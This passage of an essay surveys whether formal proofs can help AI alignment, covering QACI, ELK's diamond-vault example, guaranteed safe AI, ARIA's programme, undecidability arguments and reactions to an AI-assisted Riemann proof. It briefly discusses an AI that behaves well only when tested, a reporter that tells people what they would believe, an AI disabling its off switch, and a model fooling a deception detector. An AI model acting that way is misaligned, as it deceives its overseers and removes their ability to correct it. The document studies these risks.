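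3. The definition replaces the question with a different one, and asks what the answer file would then have contained.
4. An answer can include a new question for another imaginary week, so the person can in effect think for centuries. The last answer defines the AI's goal.

Nobody could carry out this calculation exactly, so the AI would have to estimate the result. Leake and Persson wrote the whole definition as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* and believed that it had "most critical details filled in".

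Finding the file is the riskiest part. According to *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, a method that picks out the right data in one world will return garbage in the vast majority of others. The hope is that the method works often enough for the real answers to outweigh the garbage.

The definition could also fail less obviously, by locating a backup copy of the question instead of the copy that the person reads. Replacing the question in the backup doesn't change what the person sees, so every new question gets the answer to the old one. A sensible sanity-check lemma would state that putting the original question back restores the original world. A prover could prove this, but the lemma is also true for the backup, so the proof wouldn't reveal the error.

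Even with the right file, QACI assumes that this person's considered answer is a good goal. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think it is far from obvious that AI should be aligned with human preferences at all, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. QACI turns a question about values into mathematics, but choosing the person and how long they get to think still requires moral judgement.

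### Whether an AI's concepts match ours

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a different problem in ARC's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show after any series of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video still appears to show the diamond, but the predictor may have some internal representation of the theft, because the theft helps to explain the video.

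The owners want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal state. They can train it only on scenes where people know the answer. Two very different reporters could both be right about 10,000 such scenes:

- A **direct translator** finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe.

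They disagree about the photograph, but the owners can't use that scene for training unless they already know about the trick.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a solution by playing two roles. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a case in which the method would produce the human simulator. The case must be possible but needn't be likely. For example, the builder might penalize slow reporters, since simulating a person should take more computation than looking up a fact. The breaker replies that the predictor may be so large, and organized so differently from a human mind, that translation is slower than simulation. The builder might instead give people AI assistants to help them label harder scenes. The breaker replies that a cleverer thief could fool both the people and their assistants, and that the reporter could learn to simulate the assisted person.

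The builder's claim that a given training method produces the direct translator for every predictor of a certain kind looks almost like a conjecture. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" makes the breaker's cases more exact by modeling both human and AI understanding as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables affect each other. But someone still has to define "direct translator", which is easy if one variable in the predictor plainly stands for the diamond. If the predictor tracks only atoms, or patterns with no human name, the definition has to specify which patterns count as the diamond being there and whether a perfect synthetic replacement would count.

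Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about translating concepts doesn't apply here, because it assumes that both minds make the same predictions, and the owners don't foresee the theft.

The same difficulty affects attempts to write safety rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Checking this rule would require reliably extracting an AI system's beliefs, which is hard when nobody understands its internal workings.

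### How a training process generalizes

Suppose developers train an AI system to shut down on request in 10,000 simulated offices. Will it also shut down on request when it runs a power station?

Whether a trained network obeys in a single conversation is already a formal question. The training code, the data and the random numbers determine the network, so the claim that it obeys is either true or false. The simplest proof is to train the network and run it. The question is hard to state formally for all the situations the system will meet, because nobody has a list of them.

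Testing can fill the gap only if we assume that future situations will resemble the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" is fairly weak here, since a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the test about 37 per cent of the time. The conclusion may also stop being true if other drivers learn that the car always gives way and start to cut in front of it.

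The assumption is least likely to hold in the cases that most worry alignment researchers. A system that can tell when it is being tested could behave well in every test and badly afterwards.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a rigorous theory of how networks generalize could justify conclusions that go beyond the tests. They compare this to bridge building: about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a deeper understanding of engineering has since reduced the rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers still have to measure the strength of their steel, though, and such a theory would presumably need measurements of real networks too. ARIA lists whether alignment methods generalize to much more capable systems as an open question that it continues to monitor.

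### Harm in the physical world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", an approach in which AI systems come with guarantees about their effects on the world. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how any action the AI might take would affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

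For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather, the car's other parts and the people nearby. The specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. While the car drives, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and if they don't, a backup system with simpler rules would take over.

The model can allow for a range of human behaviour, such as a pedestrian who might step into the road at any moment, instead of predicting exactly what people will do. The proof must then cover the whole range. A car proven safe this way would be less useful, because it would have to pass every pedestrian slowly.

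In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. They point out that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They imagine chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys the rules, and DNA synthesizers and drones that require similar proofs before they act. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

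They would begin with specifications much easier than "don't drive humanity extinct". One is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, which they call quite easy to write formally. But a system can meet this kind of specification and still not protect anyone. They report that the code preventing an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. A lock with that code could provably refuse every invalid code and still open for anyone who guessed the valid one.

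### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal proofs will soon give strong guarantees against the most serious threats. His main objection is that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. Before NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in its software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

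He also thinks the models are out of reach. He argues that to know for certain whether a new virus is harmful, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Even a perfect simulator would need data about the body's initial state. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes at that rate. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, the modeller wouldn't know whose brain to simulate, because anyone could repost the chatbot's answer anywhere.

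Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says proofs about biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious proposal than the one that Dalrymple and colleagues made. They had suggested DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating anybody. The reply is fair, though Dickson also quotes a passage in which they hope to bound the risk of harmful uses more generally. How much biology a proof needs depends on what the machine should do:

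| The machine will make | What the specification needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except known pathogens | A list of dangerous sequences | It misses new pathogens |
| Only approved sequences | A list of safe sequences | It refuses useful new ones |
| Anything harmless | A model of human biology | Nobody can build the model |

Dickson's argument is convincing for the last machine, but does little damage to the other two.

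Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the worry that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that an AI system can be a serious danger only if its plans work reliably, and that if it can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an attacker has to predict the results of just one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. People might also be unable to read the AI's model, which would leave them with the same problem as the owners of the diamond.

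They also reply, more convincingly, that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

Defenders of formal methods also expect AI to make verification much less work. Provers have improved greatly since Dickson wrote, but his main objections concern models and data, which better provers don't supply.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

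ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to demonstrate its guarantees on physical systems such as energy grids, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". It has since moved away from both aims.

*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why ARIA had cancelled a competition to choose a team to develop specialized AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. General-purpose models were improving so fast that ARIA expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. It moved the £18 million to a general toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. In May 2026 ARIA added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

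ARIA has also dropped its planned second funding call for physical applications, although existing projects will run to completion. Cybersecurity is now the priority. By December 2026, ARIA was spending £22 million on eight projects testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices. It still hopes to extend the methods to physical systems later. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

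These changes move funding towards problems that people already know how to write specifications for. ARIA attributes the changes to fast AI progress and to politics, so they don't show that Dickson was right.

### Not yet, or never?

Nobody has a good definition of a faithful translation of an AI's internal state, but people agree about many cases, including the taped photograph. A definition that got these cases right and led to useful theorems might win general acceptance. The mathematician on Manifund says theoretical AI safety is at a "pre-formalization stage", which suggests that at least some of its questions could be stated formally but haven't been yet.

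Harm is harder to define formally, because it has borderline cases that people will keep disputing. ARIA mentions specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. By that standard, a robot lifeguard that watches a swimmer drown has caused no harm. A pool's operators could choose a different standard for their lifeguards, so workable definitions seem possible for particular uses, even if a universal one isn't.

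Questions about what people *ought* to value may never get an agreed formal statement. Two people could understand a definition of CEV, agree about everything it implies, and still disagree about whether to use it because one of them cares more about animals. A more precise definition wouldn't resolve their disagreement. ARIA wants research on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks. They could vote on which definition to use, but the losing side may still think the chosen definition is wrong.

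Researchers can often state exactly what they want to know about how a trained system generalizes, but they have to run experiments to find out.

### Theorems with a blank to fill in

A prover can help before anyone has stated the whole question. Theorists can leave a blank for the part they can't define and prove something that is true however people fill it in. The quantilizer theorem works like this, because its bound holds for every non-negative cost. Here is another example in Lean:

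```lean
theorem safe_policy {State Action : Type*} [Nonempty Action]
    (harm : State → Prop) (step : State → Action → State)
    (h : ∀ s, ¬ harm s → ∃ a, ¬ harm (step s a)) :
    ∃ policy : State → Action,
      ∀ s, ¬ harm s → ¬ harm (step s (policy s)) := by
  sorry
```

In the theorem, `harm` is a blank that can stand for any property of the state of the world. The world model, `step`, gives the next state after each action. The assumption `h` is that every harmless state has at least one action that leads to a harmless state. The theorem is that, under this assumption, some policy never moves from a harmless state to a harmful one. This is true whether `harm` means "someone is injured" or "the walls are green", so the theorem's value for safety depends entirely on how people define `harm`.

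Another approach is to assume an oracle, a black box that answers a certain kind of question. The debate theorems treat human judgement as an oracle, and Kosoy's theorem assumes an advisor who never enters a trap. These theorems don't have to define good judgement, but they guarantee nothing when the judgement is bad.

A formal statement can also leave blank a number that someone has to measure, such as a world model's error rate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the world model. They say that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the policy will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound shrinks exponentially as n grows.

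Writing this in Lean would expose an ambiguity in ε. Suppose the model makes exactly one error in every 100 steps, at a random step. Each step then has a 1 per cent chance of error, and the formula guarantees a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of no errors. But the model is certain to make an error, so the true chance is zero. The formula is correct if ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been none so far*. In this example, that chance reaches 100 per cent by the last step. A prover could easily find such a counterexample, but someone would still have to measure ε and hope that it stays the same in new situations.

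### Is alignment undecidable?

Some writers think proofs of safety are impossible in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that even if someone could build a safe system, no one could prove it safe. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that several limits in logic and computing make complete control of very capable AI unattainable.

A common version of this argument relies on Rice's theorem, from the 1950s. The theorem applies to any property that concerns what programs do and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for *every* program whether it has such a property.

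No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever launch a missile. Suppose a checker could. Take any harmless program X, and write a new program that runs X and then launches a missile. The new program launches a missile if and only if X finishes, so the checker could decide whether any such X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

Developers don't have to check every possible program. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program that adds two numbers and stops will never launch a missile. Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is often better to create code and its proof together than to write the code first and look for a proof later. Developers can also use a restricted language, such as one in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, so that every program finishes. Rice's theorem allows a checker that accepts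 only programs with valid proofs, though such a checker will reject some safe programs.

Engineers have already formally proved real systems correct, such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. According to ARIA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers, even on a helicopter with people on board.

Haider's conclusion also depends on a demanding definition of control, which includes being able to predict everything the AI will do. Safety doesn't always require such prediction. One can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves without knowing which moves it will make.

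A language model with fixed weights and a limit on input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a computer could check them all. Questions about its behavior on those inputs are therefore decidable, and Rice's theorem isn't the main obstacle for trained networks. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs of length 1,000, so a brute-force check would never finish. A proof would need a shorter method, and finding one is already difficult for very small networks.

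Tegmark and Omohundro instead argue that, because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it. This is correct for a finite formal model, but the shortest proof could be too long to write down, and a violation could be just as hard to find. So failing to find a proof is weak evidence that a system is dangerous.

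*On Controllability of AI* also quotes a better objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof about a real AI system would be based on current physics and might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Like most of Dickson's doubts, this one is about the world model, not undecidability.

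## Is the hard part the statement or the proof?

In early 2022 OpenAI announced a prover that could solve some school olympiad problems in Lean. In the comments on *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*, one reader doubted that such systems would do much for alignment. The reader thought the core difficulty was producing definitions and statements, which a proof assistant doesn't help with.

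Provers then improved much faster than most people expected. OpenAI reported that the 2022 system solved 41.2 per cent of a benchmark of high-school problems. In the same comments, Paul Christiano gave AI less than an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-level scores in July 2025, and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed 16 months later.

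The complaint about definitions has hardly changed. In 2026 the mathematician on Manifund wrote that theorists would like to prove AI systems "safe" but have no good mathematical definition of the word. If proofs had been the main obstacle, four years of better provers should have produced many new alignment theorems, but Lorell's result on natural latents is the only clear case so far. This suggests that proofs were not the main obstacle, but it isn't conclusive, because the strongest provers are only months old and few theorists have used them.

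Many alignment proofs are short. The proof of the quantilizer bound, for example, takes three lines. One sceptic of proof assistants argued that even if theorems and proofs about agency became too long and intricate for theorists to follow, formalizing them would solve few of the resulting problems.

A good statement can be valuable even without a proof. In an online debate about the value of theorems, one participant said they would be comfortable turning on an AI that was safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) was true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but computers have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Almost all the work would be in showing that the AI's safety was equivalent to the conjecture.

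The same participant thought formulating the right theorem was probably harder than proving it. The person defending theorems strongly disagreed. They already had a good idea of which theorems to look for, but their lack of mathematical training held them back. A strong prover would help someone in that position a great deal.

### How cheap proofs could improve definitions

Suppose a theorist wants to define a low-impact action, one that leaves the world much as it would have been if the AI had done nothing. The first attempt requires every property of the world to be the same in both cases:

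```lean
def LowImpact {State : Type*} (after baseline : State) : Prop :=
  ∀ P : State → Prop, P after ↔ P baseline

theorem only_inaction {State : Type*} (after baseline : State)
    (h : LowImpact after baseline) : after = baseline := by
  sorry
```

Here `after` is the state of the world after the action and `baseline` is the state if the AI had done nothing. A prover could replace the `sorry` with a one-line proof, because "being identical to the baseline" is itself a property. So an action has low impact only if it changes nothing, which rules out even making a cup of tea.

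In the second attempt, the theorist lists the properties that matter and forbids changes to them. If the list covers only injuries, money and air quality, a prover can show that an AI may disable its own off switch and still count as low-impact. The third attempt expands the list to 1,000 properties, including the off switch, and allows each action to change at most one, but a sequence of 1,000 low-impact actions can then change everything on the list.

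A current prover should find all three results quickly, so a theorist could test dozens of variants in an afternoon. But all three are mathematically correct, so the theorist still has to decide that making tea should count as low-impact and that disabling the off switch shouldn't.

Researchers have reported some quick refutations. Claude Opus 5 refuted a stronger version of the natural latents theorem, which saved its proposer from trying to prove something false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a July 2026 social media post in which Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to a famous old conjecture in algebraic geometry, which he had found with Anthropic's Fable 5. But in both cases the definitions were already settled. Alignment theorists have reported hardly any attempts to run a series of candidate definitions through a prover, so the argument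 that this would help still rests mainly on invented examples like the one above.

Making proofs easier to produce might even leave mathematicians with fewer good statements to prove. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that important conjectures are a limited resource, and that mathematicians come up with new ones while struggling with old ones, because the struggle teaches them which questions are worth asking. *Epistemic Value of Proof* similarly criticizes the view that correctness is the ultimate goal of a proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that after the Riemann proof, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said that the real question in mathematics is "why?" and that the proof didn't answer it.

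The history of debate theory supports this worry. The three researchers who found the error in the 2025 theorem later helped write its corrected version, and two of them led the work on the stronger 2026 theorem. They might not have done so if a prover had only reported that the first version was false. But a counterexample from a prover would have given them something to study much sooner.

### Can AI systems write the definitions?

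Someone responded to the 2022 complaint by asking for an AI system that could suggest conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. People who have proved many theorems sometimes learn to state new ones, and the respondent saw no reason why language models should be different.

There is some evidence for this in mathematics. When Claude failed to resolve the Riemann Hypothesis in August 2026, it wrote up a different result that nobody had requested and recommended that a number theorist check it. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians examined how the result related to earlier work, while Claude and another employee formalized it in Lean. The mathematicians could draw on more than a century of number theory to judge whether the result was interesting, but alignment theorists have no comparable body of work.

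In the July 2025 discussion of *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one commenter thought, like the student who had called for a question bank, that there might be a period when AI systems were good at mathematics but not at acting on their own. Another asked what anyone would ask the AI, and suggested the more mechanical approach of having it enumerate possible theorems that combined properties relevant to agency, but wasn't sure the idea had merit.

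Suppose theorists choose 20 such properties, and each candidate theorem claims that three of them together imply a fourth. There are 1,140 ways to choose the three and 17 choices for the fourth, which makes 19,380 candidates. At $10 each, settling them all would cost about $194,000. If one in 100 were true and nontrivial, a person could read those 194 in five weeks, at an hour each. This seems affordable, but the list can contain only theorems about properties that someone has already defined.

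Judging a new definition is harder than judging a proof. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing, and which he says includes formalizing alignment concepts. People have a fairly weak record of judging such work, as the persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics show. Even experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose approval an AI system should learn to win.

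An AI system trained to win approval might produce definitions that are convincing but wrong. One theorist, discussing this kind of "slop", described a developer who tried an AI tool meant to build entire applications. The developer called it magic after a few simple examples, but lost most of that enthusiasm within hours. The theorist expected future systems to impress people for months or years before their faults showed. A bad definition could easily last that long because it wouldn't cause anything to crash.

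Another participant replied that an AI that produces slop is a weak AI, and that one that could understand unfamiliar subjects correctly would already be close to dangerous. A third suggested a more modest approach of having the AI propose many new mathematical concepts and a person discard the bad ones. This would suit a theorist with a prover, because the prover could eliminate many of the concepts first.

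Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve the methods for supervising AI systems, including on conceptual questions. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances, but he expects to need such advances for superintelligence. If he is right, the lack of definitions doesn't have to stop progress now.

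### How cryptography got its definition

Cryptographers once had a similar problem. They agreed that encryption should hide a message, but "hide" is ambiguous and could mean only that an eavesdropper can't recover the whole message. Suppose a general encrypts either "attack" or "retreat" with a public key, which anyone can use. If the same word always produces the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper can encrypt both words and see which result matches the general's ciphertext, without decrypting anything.

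*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) proposed a stronger requirement, semantic security. An eavesdropper must be able to work out almost as much about a message without its ciphertext as they can efficiently work out with it. An equivalent definition uses a game in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one and guesses which it is. The system is secure if no efficient attacker guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time. Any public-key system that meets this definition must use randomness, because otherwise the attacker could encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matches.

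Goldwasser and Micali built a system and proved it secure, assuming that a particular problem about whole numbers is hard. Their definition of security covers anything an attacker might want to learn, so nobody has to list which facts are sensitive, which might have been impossible. The quantilizer theorem similarly needs no list of harms.

The first definition wasn't sufficient for every use because it described an attacker who only listens. A real attacker may also send altered ciphertexts and watch the response. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt messages by sending about a million altered ciphertexts to a web server and noting which ones it rejected. Theorists had already defined security against active attackers, and his attack persuaded practitioners to take those definitions seriously.

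Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, disputed how much such proofs show in practice. Most of the proofs show that anyone who could break the system could also solve a hard problem, but solving the problem may take far longer than breaking the system. Suppose the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, and turning an attack into a solution multiplies the attacker's work by 2⁴⁰. The theorem then guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, which a computer running a billion steps a second finishes in 18 minutes. They also discussed a popular encryption method from 1994 whose security proof had a gap that nobody reported for about six years. Some leading theorists sharply rejected their criticism.

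An AI prover could have found that gap, and might improve the factor of 2⁴⁰, but it couldn't have decided which attackers to include. Cryptographers learned that partly from attacks on real systems, and they could replace a system after it was broken. The comparison is therefore encouraging about how much one good definition can achieve, but less so for dangers where we may not be able to recover from the first failure.

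### Reactions to the Riemann proof

People who write about AI risk had long treated a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a warning sign. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he says unfortunately includes making better AI. Yudkowsky compares the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) calls the autumn of 2026 a revolution unlike anything in the history of mathematics.

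If Yudkowsky is right, AI development should speed up more than the search for good definitions, because nobody can test a definition conclusively. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the opposite possibility, that AI's mathematical ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. AI systems might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle with tasks like planning a wedding.

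Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that very capable AI is close but doesn't think the proof makes catastrophe more likely. In his view, AI systems became superhuman researchers before they started acting broadly in the world, which was lucky. Claude stayed on the task when people left it unsupervised for weeks. An AI that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also make sense of the billions of features inside a neural network.

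Snider relies partly on the absence of news reports of bad behaviour by Claude during the project, which is weak evidence. The comparison with neural networks also leaves out Claude's most important advantage, which was that all 175,000 files served a single statement that experts had already vetted, and Lean could check every step. Nobody has written a similar statement of what it would mean to understand billions of features.

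A reader called Random Developer replied that the news is good only if there is something for automated alignment research to find. This reader suspects that only weak alignment exists, and that it will fail the first time a superintelligence has a strong reason to break it. If so, a superhuman researcher might report that the kind of alignment people need is impossible. The reader admits that this is an intuition and not an argument.

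Random Developer also suspects that robust alignment is considerably harder than proving that P and NP are different. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. According to thezvi, the chance of an answer to P versus NP before 2028 rose on prediction markets from 5 per cent to over 50 per cent within about a week, though he calls this an overreaction. The more serious possibility is that robust alignment has no solution, which more capable provers can't change. A proof that none exists would be very useful, but provers could find one only after someone had defined robust alignment precisely.

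### The attraction of easy questions

Strong provers will probably draw researchers towards problems that provers can solve. A theorist with a formal conjecture may get a theorem within weeks, while a colleague trying to define deception may have nothing to publish for years. Lorell's theorem may be an early example, since a researcher who worked on the follow-up results doubted its importance.

Real projects also face pressure to skip formal verification. In the debate about theorems, one participant described a group that left the blockchain Ethereum to build Cardano, which was designed to suit formal verification. Cardano didn't overtake Ethereum, even though Ethereum lost hundreds of millions of dollars to hacks and other security failures. The example proves little, because Ethereum had the advantage of being first. But AI companies in a race may ignore a theorem that slows them down,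 so theorists have good reason to ask who would use a result before they formalize the question.

### If every conjecture were settled tomorrow

Suppose that from tomorrow a free prover could instantly return a proof or a refutation of any formal conjecture that has one. Conjectures that are independent of the axioms would stay open. The gains below are rough guesses:

| Research programme | What the prover would settle | What people would still need | Gain |
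|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Exact claims about a given network's outputs | Definitions of deception and harm | Very large |
| Secure software | Whether code meets its specification | Complete specifications | Very large |
| Kosoy's learning theory | The best constants and weakest assumptions | Advisors who fit the assumptions | Moderate |
| Debate | The best protocol for each model of human judgement | Evidence about how people err | Moderate |
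| Natural latents | The best constants and the open variants | Evidence that AI systems and people share observations | Moderate |
| ARC's no-coincidence conjecture | Probably nothing, if it is independent | A practical way to find explanations | Small |
| Power-seeking | The remaining variants of the theorems | Evidence about which goals training produces | Small |
| Human values | What each proposed definition implies | Agreement on which definition to use | Small |

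Work on trained networks would gain so much because many of its questions are already stated precisely. For example, the claim that no prompt of up to 1,000 word fragments makes a particular model print a particular password is either true or false, but there are far too many prompts to try. The free prover would either prove the claim or find a prompt that makes the model print the password. If it found one, developers could retrain the model and run the prover again. The same method would work for any behaviour that a program can recognize.

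Researchers couldn't state a formal conjecture about deception until someone wrote a program that recognized it, and a capable model might fool that program. An AI theorem prover could help here too, by finding an output that two proposed detectors classify differently. People would still have to decide which detector was right, but they would have much better examples to argue about.

The free prover would also help people who want to make AI more powerful. Developers already know how to write down exact questions about this, such as "Does this change to the training code lower the error on these million test questions?"
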